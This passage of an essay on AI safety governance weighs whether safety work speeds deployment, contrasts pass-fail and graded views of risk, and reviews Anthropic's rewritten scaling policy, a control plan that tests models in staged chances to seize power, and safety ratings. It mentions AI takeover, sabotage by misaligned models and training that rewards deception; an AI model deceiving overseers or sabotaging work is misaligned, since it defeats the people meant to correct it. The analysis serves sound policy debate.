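His argument depends on leaders waiting to deploy until the legible problems are solved. Suppose that will take four years, and the illegible problems will take up to ten, with every length of time equally likely. The chance of solving the illegible problems before deployment is then 40 percent. If safety researchers finish the legible problems a year early, it falls to 30 percent. But suppose instead that leaders will deploy on a fixed date, and that solving the legible problems by then adds 5 points to the chance of survival. If survival requires solving the illegible problems in time, and nothing else changes, the work lowers the chance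 of survival by 10 points when leaders wait and raises it by 5 when they don't. It does harm on average only if the chance that they wait is above one in three.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even after they saw clear evidence of a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai answered a similar objection by restating the argument so that it applies only to whichever safety problems do delay deployment. The restated argument is easier to defend but covers less, because much safety work addresses problems that don't delay deployment.

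Carlsmith's own work may reduce risk without making dangerous AI arrive sooner. A commenter who expected him to help write Anthropic's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave, thought the company would be extremely unlikely to slow down over a poor one. On that view, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without him, but with a worse spec and a higher risk of takeover. By contrast, finishing security work sooner could bring deployment forward, because Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to deploy some models only with certain security safeguards in place.

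The same commenter thought safety work would be most valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in experiments and test solutions. Being able to run those experiments would make the problems both legible and easier to solve. Dai's comparison holds the difficulty of the problems fixed, so it doesn't count this advantage. He also mentions a counterargument, which he credits to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can make progress on a less legible one. In that case, Dai would ask whether other, less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

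Another commenter distrusted arguments that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter was more worried that work on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. Their main example was training on people's ratings, which can reward deception.

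The argument is compatible with some people working at labs. A commenter suggested thinking about illegible problems first and then joining Anthropic to make them legible to its employees. Dai agreed, and hoped that Carlsmith would do more of this. A comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* described alignment work at labs as legible almost by definition, but made an exception for people who try to make illegible problems clearer to their colleagues.

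Lending legitimacy is a separate danger because it can happen even if the safety work solves nothing. If many of the policies that safety staff proposed at OpenAI were mostly for show, outsiders who took them seriously would have thought the company safer than it was. Suppose improving a weak lab makes governments slightly less worried and lowers the chance of a halt from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If the starting chance is one in a million, this subtracts 0.14 points, far more than X adds. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it subtracts less than 0.1 points, and X adds 8.3.

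The claim that partial improvements do harm is separate from the pass-fail conception, on which they have almost no effect. Suppose X still multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5 through better safety, but also multiplies them by 0.6 by hastening deployment, for a combined factor of 0.9. If the chance of survival starts at 25 percent, X lowers it by about 1.9 points. If it starts at one in a million, X lowers it by about 0.00001 points. So a person who is sure that labs are inadequate enough to make survival this unlikely has little reason to fear that safety work will speed them up, though they may worry that it will make a halt less likely. A supporter of the graded conception has much more reason to fear a project that backfires.

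Dai thinks humanity clearly shouldn't be attempting the transition to advanced AI now, and that stopping development is the option least likely to have unforeseen complications. His argument doesn't require catastrophe to be nearly certain. He also thinks MIRI's campaign relies too heavily on one danger, an AI takeover caused by misalignment. If there were a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold back, even though many illegible problems would remain.

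## Bars and grades in the rules that labs are held to

Whatever shape the success curve has, someone must decide yes or no on whether a lab may train or release its next model. There are good reasons to set a bar for this decision in advance, though a supporter of the graded conception could instead decide case by case, weighing the extra risk against the benefits.

A bar is easier to check than a grade. An inspector can find out whether two people must authorize access to a model's weights, but not whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen from 12 percent to 11. A bar is also harder to weaken through negotiation. Suppose a product team asks for ten exceptions in a year, each adding half a percentage point of risk. Each may seem minor compared with delaying a launch, but together they add 5 points. A lab that has promised never to release a model without a certain safeguard can turn down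 the first request without arguing about how much risk it adds.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a bar. If one person sees a 2 percent chance that the next model could help terrorists build a biological weapon and another sees a 60 percent chance, they will not agree on how much to spend on the problem now. But both can accept a rule that the lab must stop if tests show that the model can do this, because the first expects the rule never to apply and the second wants it in place if it does. Competing labs can agree to the same rule, provided each can see whether the others are following it.

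### An unacceptable plan that still helps

In 2023 Shlegeris gave a talk on how a lab might align AI powerful enough to transform the economy if it had to do so soon. The lab would use existing AIs to help people judge a new model's answers, and would put the model in staged situations where it seemed to have a chance to seize power. When he published the talk, he added that he now found the talk's attitude to risk far too relaxed. He put the chance of an AI takeover under such a plan at 10 to 20 percent, and called it "totally unacceptable" for labs to impose that risk on the world by themselves. He had lost sight of this partly because his own estimate used to be much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates still were.

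Shlegeris still thought it was worth some effort to get labs to follow a plan at least this good, because they would probably do something even riskier otherwise. He also thought that people worried about takeover might aim for a risk of about 1 percent, which would require labs to spread the automation of research over a decade instead of a year and find much better arguments for safety than tests alone can give. He therefore values improvements, as the graded conception does, but still thinks a lab that has made them should normally not go ahead.

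He made an exception for a developer already in dire circumstances, where someone else is likely to cause a catastrophe if the developer holds back. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if a lab deploys its AI and 30 percent if it waits while a careless rival deploys first. A 1 percent limit would forbid the lab from deploying, even though deploying would halve the risk. Most of the later argument about scaling policies concerns this case.

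### A limit with a duty below it

British safety regulation combines a bar with a graded duty. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks at work, set out this scheme, called the tolerability of risk, for nuclear power stations in 1988. Above an upper limit, an activity may not continue, whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. The usual limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below the limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain. At around 1 in a million a year, the regulator regards the risk as broadly acceptable and seldom asks for more.

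Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death a year. This is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but a filter that halved the risk would save one life every 40 years on average, so the operator would have to install it unless the cost was wildly excessive. If the limit were the only rule, the operator would not have to reduce the risk below 1 in 10,000. Without the limit, the graded duty would allow a plant to run at 1 in 100 if it was profitable enough.

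By this standard, Shlegeris was right to call his plan unacceptable. A 10 percent chance of a takeover that killed everyone, spread over ten years, would expose each person to a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, which is a hundred times the British limit for the public. Even the 1 percent chance he hoped for would be ten times the limit.

The scheme suits the graded conception because improvements count on both sides of the limit. On the pass-fail conception, the upper limit would decide nearly every case, since a lab would rarely be in the region where the duty to keep improving applies. On either conception, the scheme is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails, but nobody has failure rates for aligning a superintelligence. Stopping one lab may also lead its competitors to speed up, whereas closing one reactor doesn't lead the owners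 of others to run them faster.

### Scaling policies

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that labs set bars for themselves. Each developer would state which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or building more capable systems until those protections improve. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft before building it, and monitoring and restrictions on use before deploying it. For an AI that could cause human extinction, the necessary protections might require advances in basic science, and the developer might have to commit to pausing indefinitely.

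METR hoped that such policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. That appeal depends on accurate tests, and METR worried that tests might miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

METR also saw that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause for a developer that had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer could continue scaling but would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that what it was doing was no longer safe.

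Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, wrote that autumn that the world was not ready for transformative AI. He said that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general-purpose AI more capable. He was much less sure about a partial pause. If governments banned large training runs but allowed better algorithms and more chips, for example, he thought progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended.

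He supported scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different views could accept. The policies would establish that some conditions justify a pause, and people could revise those conditions later. He also liked having a first attempt to learn from, because good regulation would be hard to design. One commenter objected that political attention is limited and that a weak measure can use it up. The commenter also thought that labs should have to show that scaling is safe, and that these policies instead let them continue until someone shows it is dangerous. A supporter of the pass-fail conception has more reason than most to share the worry about weak measures, because on that conception a weak measure provides almost none of the benefit of a strong one it displaces.

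Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote let the company relax those safeguards in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this exception to cover any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

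### What replaced the pledge

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

| What an AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as those of May 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
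| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | A similar argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
| Sabotage work at an AI company or elsewhere in a way that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the AI's abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that the AI will not do this |
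| Double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the AI's alignment, and publish reports that an outsider reviews | A strong argument covering users backed by leading states, malicious employees and the AI itself |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its recommendations in the first and third rows. It makes no such prediction for the second and fourth rows, where the potential harm is greatest.

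The new policy has two other main parts. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it considers the danger justified. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must then approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model capable enough for the last row of the table and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

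Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one competitor that can't make this argument.

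Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Under the new one, it begins from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place stayed the same.

Later versions have made smaller changes. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and then gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and in July it issued version 3.4.

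### The incentive not to reach a threshold

Karnofsky led the rewrite and explained his reasons in a post the day it came out. He wrote that he wants to reduce risk on the margin, in keeping with his rejection of the pass-fail conception. He therefore judges a policy by how much it improves safety relative to the trouble it causes the business. He thinks burdensome rules that achieve little lead staff to satisfy only the letter of the rules and turn people against safety work.

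The first of his three main complaints about the old bar was that Anthropic could not meet it in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from governments that soon without something like a pause of several years. He thought it would be a bad idea for Anthropic to pause alone, because some companies close behind would see the pause as an opportunity.

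The second was that evidence of danger arrives gradually. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping people build weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial among other work, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects long periods when a lab can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He fears that a lab that stopped at the beginning of such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

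His remaining complaint was about honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require the company to pause or slow down, at enormous cost. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

A bar creates this pressure because so much depends on one judgement. Suppose evaluators think there is a 55 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the lab must pause if that chance is above 50 percent. Lowering the estimate to 45 percent removes the whole obligation. If the lab instead had to spend on safeguards in proportion to the probability, the same change would cut its required spending by less than a fifth.

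On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold, along with the duty to explain how the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models that crossed it. Some of the analysis continued, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models without waiting for a definite answer on whether they had crossed the threshold.

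A bar can sometimes be lowered easily, and it is easy to verify only if people agree on where it is. In May 2025, the same month it introduced its stronger protections, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor. According to Karnofsky, some staff had thought the goal was to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, while others had always had a lower standard in mind.

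He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been, because many departments had to cooperate and everyone knew the company had publicly adopted the goal. The policy also increased investment in security, but may have drawn attention to a few prominent measures at the expense of dull, general improvements. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and compares this to running a faster race by aiming for a personal best instead of a world record.

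This is good advice for motivating a company on the slope of the success curve, but it is a poor guide to how safe the company has to be, because the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on what Anthropic can manage by next year. A supporter of the pass-fail conception will say that the world record was what safety required. Karnofsky could answer that the industry-wide recommendations still describe what would make the risk low, and that the company has only stopped pretending it can get there alone.

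### People who had relied on the pledge

Some of the angriest replies to Karnofsky's post came from people who had taken the pledge literally. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Others said people had chosen careers partly because of it. Critics also argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

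Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He said he had always expected large revisions to a new kind of policy, and had always expected the policy to reduce risk through regulation rather than voluntary pauses. He suspected there was some truth in the claims about careers, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. He also denied that the company could revise the policy at will, since this change had taken a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025.

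A year's delay is a real obstacle, but it protects the public only if the company needs more than a year to abandon an inconvenient rule. It also does little for someone who joined Anthropic or defended it on the understanding that the rule would hold when following it became burdensome. Such a pledge matters when it is burdensome to keep, and Karnofsky's case for the change rests largely on that burden.

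Another commenter doubted that a developer can be "cautious" apart from what it does, and saw no reason to keep calling a lab cautious if it moves as fast as an incautious one to keep up. Responding to a similar worry, Karnofsky said that Anthropic was not promising to go ahead whatever the risk, and would have to justify going ahead in a Risk Report. He would not want it to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. But he doesn't believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The pauses of summer 2026 don't clearly refute him, since they were short and followed embarrassing incidents.

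Critics also pointed to financial interests. Karnofsky's family and Anthropic's chief executive both stand to gain from the company's success, so a policy that lets it continue is worth a great deal to them. This is a reason to look for outside opinions. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first reacted badly to the new version but became more favourable as they studied it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reports, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

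The value of the lost pledge depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep it. Suppose a pause would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the new reports and goals lower it by 0.2 points. Then the old policy was better only if the company was more than 10 percent likely to pause. Someone who thinks a lone pause would do no good, as Karnofsky often does, will prefer the new policy however likely a pause was. Someone who thinks only a worldwide halt can prevent catastrophe may value the pledge mainly for the alarm a pause would have raised, and will find a paragraph in a Risk Report a weak replacement.

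Karnofsky had written that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and several people concluded from his argument that Anthropic should be much louder in saying so. Williams and Freund similarly think Anthropic's own reasoning commits it to pushing harder for regulation. One commenter noted that the EU's code of practice for AI already tells developers to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. The code is voluntary, though companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it leaves much of the judgement to the developer.

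OpenAI moved towards a compulsory bar in September 2026, when it said that safety cases should be required before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This is close to the "strong argument" in Anthropic's recommendations. A requirement on every developer would remove much of the reason for dropping the pledge, because a careful lab would no longer fall behind its competitors by waiting. Someone would still have to judge the arguments. Anthropic thinks third parties should do this, and that countries should harmonize their standards of evidence so that they don't compete to be lenient. If the judges know no more than the labs about aligning a superintelligence, they will have to choose between approving weak arguments and approving none. Shlegeris doubts that competition will let labs meet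 such a standard voluntarily. That is a reason to make the standard compulsory, but also to expect the labs to press for a lower one.

### Grades for whole companies

Outsiders can also grade a company without setting any bar. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. The institute gathers public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, overall grades ran from C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI to D− for Alibaba. No company scored higher than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

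An overall grade can hide the result that matters most here. Suppose a company's grade is a simple average over six areas, and its grade for sharing information rises from a D to a B. On the usual American scale, where a D is worth 1 point and a B is worth 3, its average rises by a third of a point, enough to lift a C to a C+, even if its plans for superintelligence haven't changed. Under the weakest-link rule, the company would have stayed at a D.

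RAND's security levels are more informative about the one dimension they cover, because each level refers to a class of attacker instead of a panel's opinion.

| Level | Attacker that the lab should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
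| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each row is a pass-fail test, and together the rows form a scale. A lab that moves from the second level to the third has shut out a known group of thieves, whether or not its rivals have done the same. The steps are very unequal, though, since the thieves' budget grows tenfold from the third level to the fourth and a hundredfold from the fourth to the fifth.

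The level of security a lab needs can also change without any change at the lab. For AI that could double the pace of progress, Anthropic recommends that labs across the industry be secure against the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Countries inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore lower the bar for labs in both countries. If the agreement collapsed, the bar could rise again and those labs could suddenly fall short of it.

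If every company is below the bar, a better grade does not show that one of them is much less likely to cause a catastrophe, but grades can still help predict whether any of them will reach the bar in time. Suppose labs need to rise two levels before AI becomes dangerous, and each level has been taking them 18 months. At that pace they will need three years, which is too slow if dangerous AI is two years away. Supporters of the pass-fail conception also need grades to make this prediction, because a record of repeated failures doesn't show whether a lab is getting closer to the bar.

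Grades also encourage companies to compete. Karnofsky now puts more hope in companies matching one another's Risk Reports and Roadmaps than in the wording of their policies. Such competition can help the worst companies catch up with the best, but it gives the leader little reason to go further. In SaferAI's ratings, even a company that copied every rival's best practice would fall far short of full marks. A published pass mark would give the leader a target. Without one, readers may take a C+ for a pass, as it would be at most American schools, even when the experts who gave it also gave the company a D for its plans to control superintelligence.
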